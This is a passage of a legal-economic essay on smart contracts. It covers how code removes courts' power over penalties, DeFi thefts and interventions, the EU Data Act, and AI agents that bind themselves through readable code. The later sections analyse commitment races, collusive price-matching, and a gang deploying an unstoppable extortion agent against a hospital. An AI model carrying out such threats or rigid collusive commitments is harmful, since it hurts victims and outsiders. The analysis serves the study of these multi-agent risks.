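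Suppose the contract instead lets Corning insist on a default trade, five-sixths of a unit for 23⅓ in total, and lets Apple make one final offer. Corning's investment saves it 6 a unit, or 5 on the default trade, which exactly covers what it invested. Corning therefore makes 10 whether or not it invests, and a slightly larger default trade would make investing more profitable. Apple needs to offer Corning only what the default trade would bring, so Apple keeps everything above that, including the whole 8 from its own investment. Both invest and together make the full 20.

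The second method, a revelation scheme, makes the parties disclose facts that a judge cannot check. In Eric Maskin's version, both parties state at the same time what the glass is worth to Apple, and both pay a fine if their answers differ. Each then has reason to tell the truth if the other does, but also to lie if the other tells the same lie.

John Moore and Rafael Repullo removed that flaw in 1988 by adding a challenge. Suppose Apple and Corning both know that the glass costs 10 to make. If Apple says it values the glass at 40, it pays 40. If it says 32, Corning may accept that price or challenge it. After a challenge, Apple pays a fine of 30 to an outsider and may then buy the glass for 22, or refuse that price and bargain.

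| True value to Apple | Apple's gain from buying at 22 | Apple's gain from bargaining, with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 15 |
| 32 | 10 | 11 |

Apple buys at 22 only if it lied. Corning then receives the fine as well as the 22, so it profits from challenging a lie. If Apple told the truth, it refuses to buy, and Corning itself has to pay the outsider 30. Corning therefore challenges only lies. Apple does better to admit to a value of 40 and gain nothing than to lie, pay the fine and end up 12 worse off.

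Both methods fail if the parties can agree to ignore the rules. If Corning rejects Apple's final offer, both may prefer to keep talking. If they owe the outsider a fine, they can agree to cancel it and share the money. A penalty for breaking the rules would help, but it has to go to an outsider, because a penalty payable to Corning would change what Corning wants Apple to do. A court might also refuse to enforce the penalty.

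### Penalties paid to strangers

Holden and Malani therefore propose a smart contract, a program that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. It would run on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep and nobody can easily alter. Apple would deposit money with the program. If the program detected a second offer or a refusal of the default trade, it would send the money to randomly chosen accounts and publish the keys to them. Holden and Malani compare this to a pile of cash on a Manhattan street corner. Since anyone on the network could take the money, Apple and Corning would have nobody to negotiate with.

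A court could not reverse the transfer either, because doing so would require control of most of the network's computing power or, on some networks, most of its tokens. It might instead order Corning to compensate Apple. But the program could then raise Apple's penalty by the same amount, so Apple would gain nothing by suing.

The parties could still cheat by trading twice. If Apple could have forced the price down by 4, it could pay the full price under the first contract and buy a second unit from Corning at 4 below its normal price. The program could treat a cheaper second sale as a breach, but that would also punish an honest price cut after Corning's costs fell. The program could also monitor the parties' messages and bank accounts, but Holden and Malani admit that some banks do not allow access and that no program can monitor conversations held in person. This is a serious weakness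 for a contract about glass, which changes hands outside the network.

They concede other practical limits. The parties must lock up enough money to cover the penalty, or arrange a loan for it. The program cannot forgive an honest mistake, such as an employee sending a draft of the final offer too early. The schemes also assume that Apple and Corning agree about values and costs. According to later theoretical work by Holden and others, even tiny disagreements can make truth-telling unprofitable in a scheme with a challenge stage. In their experiments, though, the schemes did better when the disagreements were smaller. If the parties know too little to design such a scheme, the program can only punish every change, and the objection to Jolls applies again.

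Holden and Malani regard government as the biggest legal obstacle. They doubt that legislators would ban blockchains, because the financial industry finds them too useful. A ban on programs that impose penalties is more plausible, since it would extend the present rule against penalty clauses. They expect such a ban to be hard to enforce, because both sides want the penalty when they sign and so have no reason to report it, and a court cannot get the money back afterwards. To enforce it, legislators would have to reward whistleblowers, let outsiders sue or make such programs a crime. When they wrote, Holden and Malani were both consultants to a start-up in this field, and Malani also advised a blockchain company, though they say that neither role bears on their argument.

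One argument against the penalty rule is that sophisticated companies choose penalty terms freely, so courts should use any ban only to protect weaker parties who may have signed under pressure. But if a judge reads the program after it has run, the money has already gone to strangers, and the judge can do no more for a party who was coerced than for one who signed willingly.

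## From 2016: contracts executed by code

Holden and Malani's program would give a party's money to strangers, where no judge could recover it. Most smart contracts do more ordinary things, such as swap one digital token for another or lend against a deposit. They are still difficult for courts, because the program already holds the assets when a dispute starts. The computer scientist Nick Szabo described smart contracts in the 1990s, and they became practical on a large scale after the Ethereum blockchain opened in 2015.

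### How a program holds and pays out money

An Ethereum account has an address and a balance in ether, the network's currency. The owner of an ordinary account moves the ether by signing with a private key, which is a secret number. A smart contract is a program with its own address and balance but no private key. Ether leaves it only when someone calls the program and the conditions in its code are met.

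Suppose the workshop promises to deliver a machine by 1 June or pay 400, and deposits the 400 with a program when it signs. A carrier's scanner records the delivery, and an oracle, a service that feeds outside facts to programs, passes the record to the blockchain. If the machine arrives by 1 June, the workshop can withdraw its 400. Otherwise the buyer can withdraw it by sending a transaction to the program. The computers that run the network all execute the same code and record the transfer, which neither the workshop nor a bank can stop.

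Suppose a flood delays the lorry by a day, which costs the buyer 2. Under a written contract, the buyer would have to sue for the 400. A court would probably find the clause a penalty and award 2, so he would not bother. Under the program, he receives the 400 on 2 June, and the workshop has to sue to get 398 back. If the lawsuit costs 50, it is worth bringing only if the chance of winning and collecting is better than about one in eight. If the agreed sum were 60, the chance would have to be above 86 per cent. The law of penalties is the same in every case, but a court limits a promise by declining to enforce it, which it can no longer do once the money has moved.

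To claim restitution, the workshop must first find somebody to sue. An address does not identify its owner, who may live in a country whose courts ignore the judgment. The law may also favour whoever holds the money. Under the German rule on penalties already paid, for example, the workshop would have to argue that a program's transfer of the deposit does not count as payment.

Max Raskin's *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) calls a smart contract weak if a court can alter it fairly easily after it has run, and strong if altering it would be prohibitively difficult. He writes that courts facing a strong contract are "helpless ex post". Starter interrupters, which are already in use, let a lender disable a borrower's car after a missed payment. A contract enforced this way is weak by Raskin's definition, because a judge can order the lender to switch the car back on. In 2005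 a bankruptcy court in Arkansas held that a dealer had violated the automatic stay when such a device disabled a bankrupt customer's car.

Raskin's test depends on the cost of altering the contract, but a court may not need to alter it. If the buyer is a local company, the judge can order it to repay 398, as with any other debt, without changing the blockchain. A smart contract is completely beyond the courts' reach only when whoever received the money is too.

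### The DAO

The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund that existed only as a program on Ethereum. In May 2016 investors sent it about 12 million ether, worth some $150 million, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. According to its website, the code prevailed over any description of it.

On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund. An investor who disagreed with the others could move his share into a new fund, and the program sent him the ether before it reduced his balance. The attacker received the ether through his own program, which immediately requested the same withdrawal again before the balance changed. He repeated this until he had taken about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed that he had only used a feature of the code and threatened to sue anyone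 who took the ether from him. Nobody has confirmed who wrote it, but its argument followed from the fund's own terms.

The program's rules required ether in a new fund to stay there for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a version of the network's software that moved the DAO's ether, including what the attacker had taken, to a program from which investors could withdraw their money. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent of the votes favoured the change, although the poll covered only a small fraction of all ether. On 20 July most of the people who ran the network's computers adopted the new version, a change of rules known as a hard fork.

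The developers who wrote the fork and the operators who chose to run it decided the outcome without a judge. A minority kept running the old software, and their version survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept his coins. The fund's size helped the fork win support, since the fund held about a seventh of all ether and many of those deciding had money in it. A workshop trying to recover 398 would not get the same remedy.

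### Who has stepped in since

In later cases smaller groups have held the power. In February 2022 a thief took 120,000 ether, worth about $320 million, from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains. The trading firm Jump Crypto, which had bought Wormhole's developer, replaced the money. The thief later put some of the proceeds into lending accounts through an application called Oasis and switched on a feature that sold assets automatically when prices fell. That feature let programs under Oasis's control act on the thief's accounts, and any four of twelve key holders could change those programs.

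On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to recover the assets. Oasis moved them to a court-authorised third party, which analysts who traced the transactions identified as Jump. The recovery was worth about $140 million after loans. Oasis said the operation was possible only because of a flaw in its controls that it had not known about. The court could give an order to the company behind the application, which the thief had treated as beyond anyone's control.

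On some networks the validators, the computers that check transactions, have acted together to freeze or recover stolen money. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. Validators refused to process transactions from the attacker's addresses, which trapped about $162 million. Barbosa reports in *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty* that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security firm OtterSec then won community approval to seize the money with a special signature. The Gnosis network went further in December 2025, when it used a hard fork to recover about $9.4 million from another theft. It warned operators who refused the new software that they could lose rewards or, in extreme cases, part of their deposits.

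One commentator quoted by Barbosa asked whether Gnosis would now fork for every hack, or only above some percentage of losses. Application developers might also become careless about security if they expected the network to rescue their customers. Courts also have to decide which losses justify relief, but they publish reasons and follow earlier decisions, which makes it easier for the next victim to predict the outcome.

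The 2026 cases brought these private powers before courts. On 18 April an attacker used a forged message to obtain about $292 million of tokens from the Kelp DAO project, and moved part of the proceeds to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Three days later Arbitrum's Security Council, whose twelve members can make emergency changes if nine agree, took 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the attacker's address. Mondaq's *DeFi Exploits, On-chain Interventions, And The Private Key* explains that the council briefly upgraded the contract that passes messages to Arbitrum, so that it could send a transaction as if the attacker had signed it, and reversed the upgrade in the same step. The council had input from law enforcement but announced no court order.

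The transfer let other claimants pursue the ether. While it was at the attacker's address, a restraining notice could have bound only the attacker. COINTURK's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH'yi Aave'ye taşıyacak* reports that a law firm representing families with $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea obtained a restraint on the ether. The firm argued that the ether should go to the families because North Korea had stolen it. Aave, a lending service that was organising compensation for the theft, replied that a thief does not acquire ownership and that the attribution to North Korea rested largely on internet rumours. Judge Margaret Garnett of the federal court in New York let Arbitrum's token holders vote to send the ether to Aave, protected the voters from liability, and preserved the families' claim. If the families win, Aave must hand over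 the money.

Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens have the simplest control. Circle can blacklist an address in the program for its token, USDC, which blocks every transfer involving that address. Cryptonews' *Multichain Wins Ruling to Freeze $63M in Stolen USDC* describes a freeze Circle imposed in 2023 at the direction of US prosecutors, after a theft from the service Multichain. The prosecutors later dropped their warrant because they could not identify the hackers, which left Circle without a legal basis for the freeze. In October 2025 a New York bankruptcy judge ordered Circle to keep the tokens frozen while Multichain's liquidators pursued them.

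All these powers were used after hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Circle and its competitor Tether froze $2.7 billion, and the US Justice Department got court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack*. A court in Abu Dhabi's financial zone froze up to $6.5 billion in assets belonging to people it could not name. ITWeb's *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* reports that Binance may serve the orders through the blockchain and circulate a constantly updated list of 26,000 addresses. Arbitrum's council acted again on 30 October. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated article, says the council took 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of the network's tokens. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote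 to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) gives almost the same amounts and reports that the vote on returning them reached quorum in early December.

Every one of these cases began with a theft, and none involved an agreed clause that a court would have cut down. They show that many supposedly unstoppable programs have somebody who can stop them or move the assets, but the people with that power have used it in response to large and obvious wrongs. Whether 400 is out of all proportion to a buyer's legitimate interest is a different kind of decision, and an emergency council has little reason to make it.

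### The case for certainty

Bushansky (2026), in *Smart Contracts*, argues that the loss of judicial discretion is worth accepting. In most online trade one side performs first, so a merchant worries about shipping goods and not being paid, while a customer worries about paying and receiving nothing. A program can remove both worries by making the exchange simultaneous. If two strangers want to swap ether for dollar tokens, the program completes both transfers or neither. In such a market, the workshop could not take 100 and build nothing. This benefits people who could never afford to sue a stranger abroad.

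Execution by code covers only things that the program can hold. If a contract is for a machine delivered by lorry, somebody, known as an oracle, has to report to the program whether the machine came and whether it works. The buyer must trust the oracle much as he would otherwise trust a court to find the facts, but he cannot appeal.

Bushansky also presents smart contracts as a revival of nineteenth-century contract law, in which the parties settled everything when they signed and each looked after his own interests. He links this to the legal philosopher Peter Benson's theory that a contract transfers an entitlement at the moment of agreement, so that performance only delivers what already belongs to the other side. The history does not fit well, because nineteenth-century judges voided penalties, refused to order singers to sing and excused the owners of a burnt music hall from their contract.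 A program that pays out 400 for a day's delay is closer to the penal bond before Chancery began to relieve debtors.

Raskin also favours little legal intervention, but because he treats smart contracts as self-help, like changing the locks to keep out a squatter. He thinks that legislatures and courts should not discourage them. He makes an exception for some unconscionable contracts, comparing the parties to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. He also describes a man who has a device put in his brain that causes crippling pain if he fails to mow a lawn. No court would enforce that arrangement for an employer, but a rule against ordering people to work would not stop the pain, so regulators would have to prohibit the device itself.

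People have tried before to use machines to avoid legal liability. In the nineteenth century, the British bookseller Richard Carlile, who had already been to prison for what he sold, built a clockwork machine that dispensed forbidden books, hoping the Crown could not prove who had sold them. Raskin notes that the courts convicted Carlile and his employee anyway.

Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell argued in *Contracts Ex Machina* (2017) that comparing code to contract law is a mistake because the two do different jobs. Contract law mainly settles grievances after something has gone wrong, while a smart contract ensures performance in advance. They write, in a line Bushansky quotes, that smart contracts do more than make enforcement easier, since "they make enforcement unavoidable". Grievances will remain, but more of them will come from people who want a completed transaction undone, as in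 the workshop's claim for 398. This is a better account than the claim that code replaces courts, but it is little help to someone whose opponent is anonymous.

In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017), Sklaroff objects that smart contracts are costly to make, and traces the cost to three features. Automation requires the parties to define every term fully. Decentralisation makes performance depend on verification by third parties. Anonymity removes the business context that would otherwise give meaning to a term. A written contract can require "reasonable endeavours" and leave the details until somebody needs them, but a program needs a rule for each case. The parties must therefore spend more on drafting or accept wrong results, especially when prices and conditions change quickly.

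A written contract also lets the promisee overlook a breach. A buyer who values his supplier may ignore a delivery that is a day late, or use it later as a reason to ask for a favour. A program transfers the penalty at once. The buyer could send the money back, but the supplier would have lost the use of it in the meantime, and the two firms would have had a dispute that neither wanted.

Sklaroff compares smart contracts to electronic data interchange, a technology from the 1970s that let firms exchange orders as computer messages. Its promoters also expected it to replace paper contracts. It cut some costs, but people still formed and adjusted the agreements. The comparison suggests that firms will use smart contracts for the routine parts of a deal and keep a written contract for the rest. It applies less well to token swaps, where the terms are short and the program can hold everything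 that changes hands.

### Exits written into the program

Programmers can build in a way out of a contract before anyone deposits money. The simplest is a pause function, which lets a particular address stop withdrawals. An upgrade key is more powerful. Users deal with a program that holds the assets but runs the code of a second program, and whoever has the key can replace that second program. Most projects divide the key among several people so that no one can use it alone.

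The danger is that somebody will steal or misuse the key. On 1 April 2026 attackers took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana network, without breaking its code. According to Mondaq, they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences, deposited more than $1 million of their own, and obtained what was effectively open-ended authorization from the council that held the administrative rights. They then introduced a worthless token, inflated its price, used it as collateral, and withdrew real assets in twelve minutes.

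Designers often add a time lock, a compulsory delay between announcing a change and making it. A two-day lock lets users who distrust a change withdraw before it takes effect. But if Arbitrum's council had been required to wait two days, the thief could have moved the Kelp money first. One compromise is to let a few people freeze assets immediately and require a slower vote before anyone moves them. The council came close to this when it seized the ether and let token holders decide where to send it.

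A deadline helps when one side disappears. Without one, the program holds the payment for ever if the buyer never confirms delivery, so he can ask the seller for a discount in return for confirming. Releasing the payment after fourteen days unless he objects removes that threat, but a buyer who is in hospital for those two weeks loses his chance to object.

Arbitration covers the cases that nobody could program. The parties can hold the money at an address with three keys, one each for the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator, and any two keys can move it. The arbitrator is needed only if the buyer and seller disagree, and then decides the dispute and signs with the winner. In 2021 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, published rules that let an arbitrator use any key available to him to change or cancel a digital asset in dispute. He can then cut the 400 to 2 before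 anyone is paid, which puts the burden back on the buyer, as paper contracts do.

Some services, such as Kleros, use anonymous jurors instead. The service picks them at random from people who have deposited tokens, and jurors who vote with the minority lose part of their deposit. This rewards jurors for guessing how the others will vote. The majority's vote will usually match the evidence in a simple case but may not in an unusual one. Sklaroff regards blockchain-based dispute resolution as radically uncertain and sees no advantage in it over ordinary litigation. That view is too strong for a $300 dispute between strangers in different countries, which no court will hear.

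### A legal duty to include an exit

These exits are all optional, but the European Union has made one compulsory, though only for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Its Data Act has applied since September 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 36 requires anyone who sells or deploys such a program to provide access controls, archive the transactions and the code, include a way to terminate or interrupt the program safely, and keep it consistent with the agreement.

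In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delete the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), the Commission's reasons were that terms such as "robustness" had no agreed standard, the required self-assessment was unclear, and a termination mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can change. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) supports deleting the article as impracticable. The committee's draft opinion, dated 5 June 2026, would keep it, on the ground that automated data sharing needs minimum standards of security and control.

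The incompatibility argument is weaker than the Commission suggests. USDC runs on public blockchains, and Circle can freeze it there. The program then stops making new transfers, but the record of past ones is unchanged. Article 36 rules out programs that nobody can stop, as it was meant to. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. The article requires a way to stop the program but doesn't settle who may use it or at whose request, and those were the central questions in the Arbitrum and Drift cases.

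The deletion is not yet law. The compromise text of 29 May in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) still removed the article. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and then had to reach agreement with the Parliament. The omnibus on AI, which the two institutions agreed in May 2026, is a separate act, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Even if article 36 survives, it would not help the workshop, because its contract is for a machine, not data.

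### The limits, one by one

| Limit | What a court does | Facts it needs | What code does by default | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty clauses | Awards ordinary damages or lowers the sum | The promisee's loss or legitimate interest | Pays the full sum | A smaller deposit, or a delay in which an arbitrator can reduce it |
| Bankruptcy | Halts collection, shares out assets and cancels the remaining debt | All the debtor's assets and debts, and her honesty | Sells the collateral as soon as its value falls too far | Loans with no claim beyond the collateral |
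| Promises to work | Refuses to order the work | Whether the promise is for personal work | Withholds pay or takes a deposit | Payment in small instalments, with no deposit |
| Damages instead of performance | Awards the value of performance less the price | What performance is worth to the promisee | Transfers the promised asset | An option to pay a fixed sum instead |
| Frustration | Ends the contract, or in some countries adapts it | What happened, who could foresee it and who took the risk | Carries on | An oracle that reports listed events, with a pause |
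| Duress | Cancels the promise | The threat, its effect and the victim's alternatives | Pays, because the signature is valid | A delay on large transfers, or a second person's signature |
| Extortion | Punishes the threatener and may forbid payment | Who made the demand, and why | Delivers the ransom | A freeze by the token's issuer |
| Renegotiation | Enforces a change that both sides accept | Whether both agreed freely | Ignores any change the code does not allow | A function that both parties must sign |

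A program can easily check a date, a signature or the market price of a token, but it cannot check most of the facts in the third column. Someone signing at gunpoint produces the same signature as a willing buyer, whether the other side is a person or an AI agent. Delaying payment helps the victim only if the attacker cannot wait, and requiring a second signature helps only if the other signer is safe from the attacker. Both measures also slow down every honest payment.

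Under ordinary law, the parties cannot waive several of these protections, but in code they do so in effect by leaving out any way to exit. A workshop that deposits 400 has not signed away the penalty rule and can still sue, but it has given up the advantage of holding the money during the dispute. A mandatory rule therefore works much like a default rule here, unless a court can find the party being sued.

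With debt, code can be gentler on a person than a written contract. Programs that lend to strangers usually require collateral worth more than the loan. If the borrower defaults, the program sells the collateral and has no claim on her wages, so she has no remaining debt for a court to discharge. If prices fall, she can still lose her whole deposit within minutes, with no automatic stay to delay the sale. She also loses the protection for her wages if the lender gets access to her income. For example, her employer could pay her through a program that sends a share of each payment to the lender first, which would recreate the wage assignment that the Supreme Court refused to enforce against Hunt. A bankruptcy judge's order would not stop the program, but the judge could order the employer to pay her some other way.

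## Agents that cannot go back on their word: theory and tests

A smart contract binds people by holding their money. An AI agent could bind itself more directly, by running code that allows it to do only what it promised and letting the other side read that code before they make a deal. The agent would keep its promise without a court to enforce it, and a court could not release it.

### Programs that read each other

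The idea is older than today's agents. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who each give a computer a program that decides whether to share their disk space. Both gain if both share, but each does best by refusing while the other shares. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard example of self-interest leaving everyone worse off. In the table, the first number in each pair is the first programmer's gain.

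| | Second shares | Second refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First refuses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each programmer gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the other does, so two self-interested programmers both refuse and get 1 each. A plain promise does not help, because if the first programmer locks in sharing, the second refuses and collects 3. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that the solution is a conditional commitment, one that depends on what the other side does.

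Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other program's, shares if they are identical, and refuses otherwise. If both programmers submit it, each gets 2. A programmer who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program refuses, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), others had described the same program as early as 1984.

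The trick is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will refuse each other if one contains an extra comment, a note that the computer ignores. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a sturdier program. It shares outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. Two such programs always share, because the chain of simulations eventually ends with one of them sharing, and the rest copy that. If the small probability is 5 per cent, a program that always refuses gets 3 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise. Its average of 1.10 is still less than it would get by sharing.

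Reading an agent's code is useful only if that code is what runs. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes processors with a sealed area that can give outsiders cryptographic proof of the code running inside. Researchers have found ways to attack these areas, for example by timing their use of memory. Schlegel and Sun also note that program equilibrium may fail if an owner can hide part of the code or change it after inspection. Nobody can predict a language model's behaviour by reading its billions of numerical weights, so the binding part of an AI agent would probably have to be a small program around the model that controls what it can sign or pay.

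### What conditional promises can support

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows which outcomes two players can reach through conditional promises. In one example, two divorcing spouses may each hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse, so both can do so and settle amicably. In general, suitable commitment devices can support any outcome the game allows, including a lottery over outcomes, provided that each player gets at least what he could guarantee himself whatever the other did. Players may also decline to commit. Tennenholtz had proved a narrower version of the theorem.

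That range includes unattractive outcomes. In the disk-space game, each programmer can always secure 1. Programs can therefore support an arrangement in which the second programmer always shares and the first shares only half the time. The first gets 2.5 on average and the second gets 1, no more than if neither shared. The second can't gain by deviating, because the first programmer's program refuses to share with any program that doesn't follow this arrangement. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that two programs that ignore each other and always refuse to share are also still an equilibrium.

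Binding promises can also hurt outsiders. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price wins no customers because its rivals' prices fall at once, so all the shops can charge customers a monopoly price. Courts can refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement, but these shops can keep prices high without one.

Some conditional promises contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each promise depend on the text of the other promise, not on the resulting price. The parties still have to choose among many possible outcomes. Kalai and colleagues compare the parties to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. People usually agree on a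 contract by talking first, but each side would like the other to sign the one that favours its own interests.

### Racing to commit

Two agents have to divide 10, and would split it evenly if neither made a commitment. Each can first lock in a demand for 9, and neither sees the other's choice until both choices are final.

| | Second agent waits | Second agent locks in 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent waits | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
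| First agent locks in 9 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent facing a demand for 9 that cannot be changed accepts 1, because refusing would leave it with nothing. An agent that commits alone therefore gains 4 over an even split. If both commit, their demands add up to 18 and both get nothing, like Schelling's house buyer and seller who have each made an irrevocable bet.

If the other side locks in with probability *q*, locking in brings 9(1 − *q*) on average and waiting brings 5(1 − *q*) + *q*. Locking in is better whenever *q* is below 80 per cent. If the two agents are alike and have no way to settle who goes first, the equilibrium is for each to lock in 80 per cent of the time. Both lock in and clash in 64 per cent of cases, and each averages 1.8 instead of the 5 it would get if both waited.

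Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents that judge actions only by their consequences will feel pressure to commit early, before they have learned or thought much. Each wants to commit first because an agent that learns of another's commitment will adapt to it. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of a reasonable request, and when they meet years later, they fight. In the division of 10, if one agent thinks its fair share is 5, the other thinks its own is 6, and both have resolved never to accept less, they get nothing because their claims add up to 11.

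Kokotajlo argues that an agent's cleverness may not prevent this, because the pressure to commit comes before the agent has become clever in the relevant ways. He thinks people seldom carry out ruinous threats partly because they cannot rewrite themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it. He called his claims vague and weakly held. They concern future systems, and no such race to commit has been observed.

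An agent could also make greedy demands unprofitable without always rejecting them. If it accepts a demand for 9 out of 10 only half the time, the greedy side averages 4.5, less than the 5 it would have received from an even split. This policy works well against an agent that knows about it before choosing its demand, but it doesn't deter one that has already locked in its demand, which is the case that makes the race dangerous.

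Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that the ability to commit also allows credible threats, extortion, brinkmanship and rigid adherence to mistaken commitments. They add that an agent trained to negotiate against too few kinds of opponents can become badly overconfident. Such an agent might lock in 9 because every opponent in training had given way.

### Threats that carry themselves out

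An extortionist can benefit from an agent that cannot back down. Suppose a gang demands 100 from a hospital that would lose 150 if the gang destroyed its files. Destroying them would leave the gang 5 worse off, counting effort and added risk of arrest, so its threat is not credible and the hospital will refuse. If the gang instead launches an agent that destroys the files unless 100 arrives by Friday, and the hospital can see that nobody can call it off, the hospital will pay and the gang will avoid the loss of 5.

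If the hospital cannot pay because a new law forbids it or its bank delays the transfer over a weekend, the hospital loses 150 and the gang loses 5. A human extortionist could accept the money on Monday. The gang could build the same leniency into the agent, but every exception gives victims another reason to hold out.

Binding code could also help some victims of data theft. If a gang could prove that only its agent held the stolen data, and that the agent would delete it on payment, victims would have more reason to pay. Similarly, Schelling's kidnapper could safely release his captive if the captive could bind himself to silence. Such proof would be difficult, since someone could have copied the data before the agent received it. If gangs did manage it, each victim would be safer after paying, but stealing data would become more profitable.

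### The hold-up game played by AI agents

Binding terms can also protect honest trade. In October 2026 Yao and colleagues reported an experiment in which two large language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, played the game in which a seller can spend 8 to adapt a unit for one buyer, with amounts now in thousands of dollars. The researchers gave each agent the full rules and told it to maximise its own principal's profit. They wrote 96 business scenarios and ran each with three pairings of seller and buyer, giving 288 games per contract type.

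Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with a firm option. They never adapted it in the 864 games with no contract, a non-binding reference price, or a renegotiable option, although renegotiable options had raised investment among people. One agent explained its choice: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

Since no seller adapted under the renegotiable option, the games could not show how buyers would have treated one who did. The researchers therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit and asked what they would do. No buyer used its option to buy at 15, and none offered more than 1 for the unit, which was worth 22, or 66 in scenarios with tripled numbers. The sellers were therefore right to expect no reward for adapting. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit in another version, the sellers made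 the same investment choices.

To test whether the language models were simply repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investment, the researchers changed the numbers. In one example, the unit was worth 14 to the buyer as it stood and 42 once adapted, and the option price was 10. The buyer would take the unit at 10 anyway, so adapting it would only cost the seller money. In all 48 games of this kind, the seller did not adapt the unit. In other games, adapting would have secured the sale at a loss, for example by spending 30 to sell at 21. Only nine of those games reached the seller's decision, all with Claude as the seller, and no seller adapted. The agents seem to have based their decisions on the numbers, though the second test is weak evidence because it rests on so few games.

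The changed numbers also show that a firm option does harm when its price is wrong. At a price of 10, the option gave the seller no reason to adapt the unit, although adapting it would have added 28 to its value for a cost below 10. The price has to be higher than both the seller's cost and the value of the unadapted unit, and lower than the value of the adapted one. Parties who misjudge those values and fix the price irrevocably will lose the gain from trade they wanted to protect.

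Several features of the experiment favoured the textbook result. The agents met once, had few possible moves, and knew all the payoffs. A buyer who offered 1 lost no future business, whereas a real customer who did this would have trouble getting the supplier to adapt the next unit. The human results came from a different laboratory set-up, so the comparison between people and agents is loose. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game between two agents, and cheaper models may play worse. In a related test, a buyer agent chose an investment and then named a price to an automated seller. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the best investment every time. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, given only the rules, lost 88.9 on average, while the best possible result averaged 137.

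Even so, the result strengthens the case for letting agents sign contracts that nobody can change. People's sense of fairness leads them to partly protect each other's investments, so a legal system that always lets them renegotiate does them less harm than theory predicts. Agents without this restraint would face the full predicted loss. Christine Jolls's proposal that courts enforce a ban on later changes therefore looks better for two purchasing agents than for two people. Firms would still need a court willing to enforce the ban, or code that did so.

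The case does not extend to every commitment an agent might make. Both sides agreed to the option before either had spent anything, while an agent that locks in a demand for 9 or launches a ransom threat does so without anyone else's consent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes between multilateral commitments, which need the consent of several parties, and unilateral ones. Consent is a good first test of which commitments should be unbreakable, but it isn't enough. A hospital may sign anything while its files are at risk, and two sellers may agree to keep prices high. The law makes some of its rules mandatory on the same two grounds, pressure and harm to outsiders.

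### Safeguards for committed agents

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose letting an agent act only after proving that the action keeps its agreement, but they caution that enforcement cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong. Other safeguards aim to limit the damage from such agreements and from conflicts between them.

An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts. The seller's option has to be firm only until the buyer has seen the unit and decided, so it can expire soon afterwards without losing any of its value. But an expiry date weakens a demand. If two agents have both locked in a demand for 9 until Friday, they can try again on Saturday, but an agent that has committed to nothing can also wait until Saturday instead of giving in. An aggressive agent therefore has no reason to include an expiry date.

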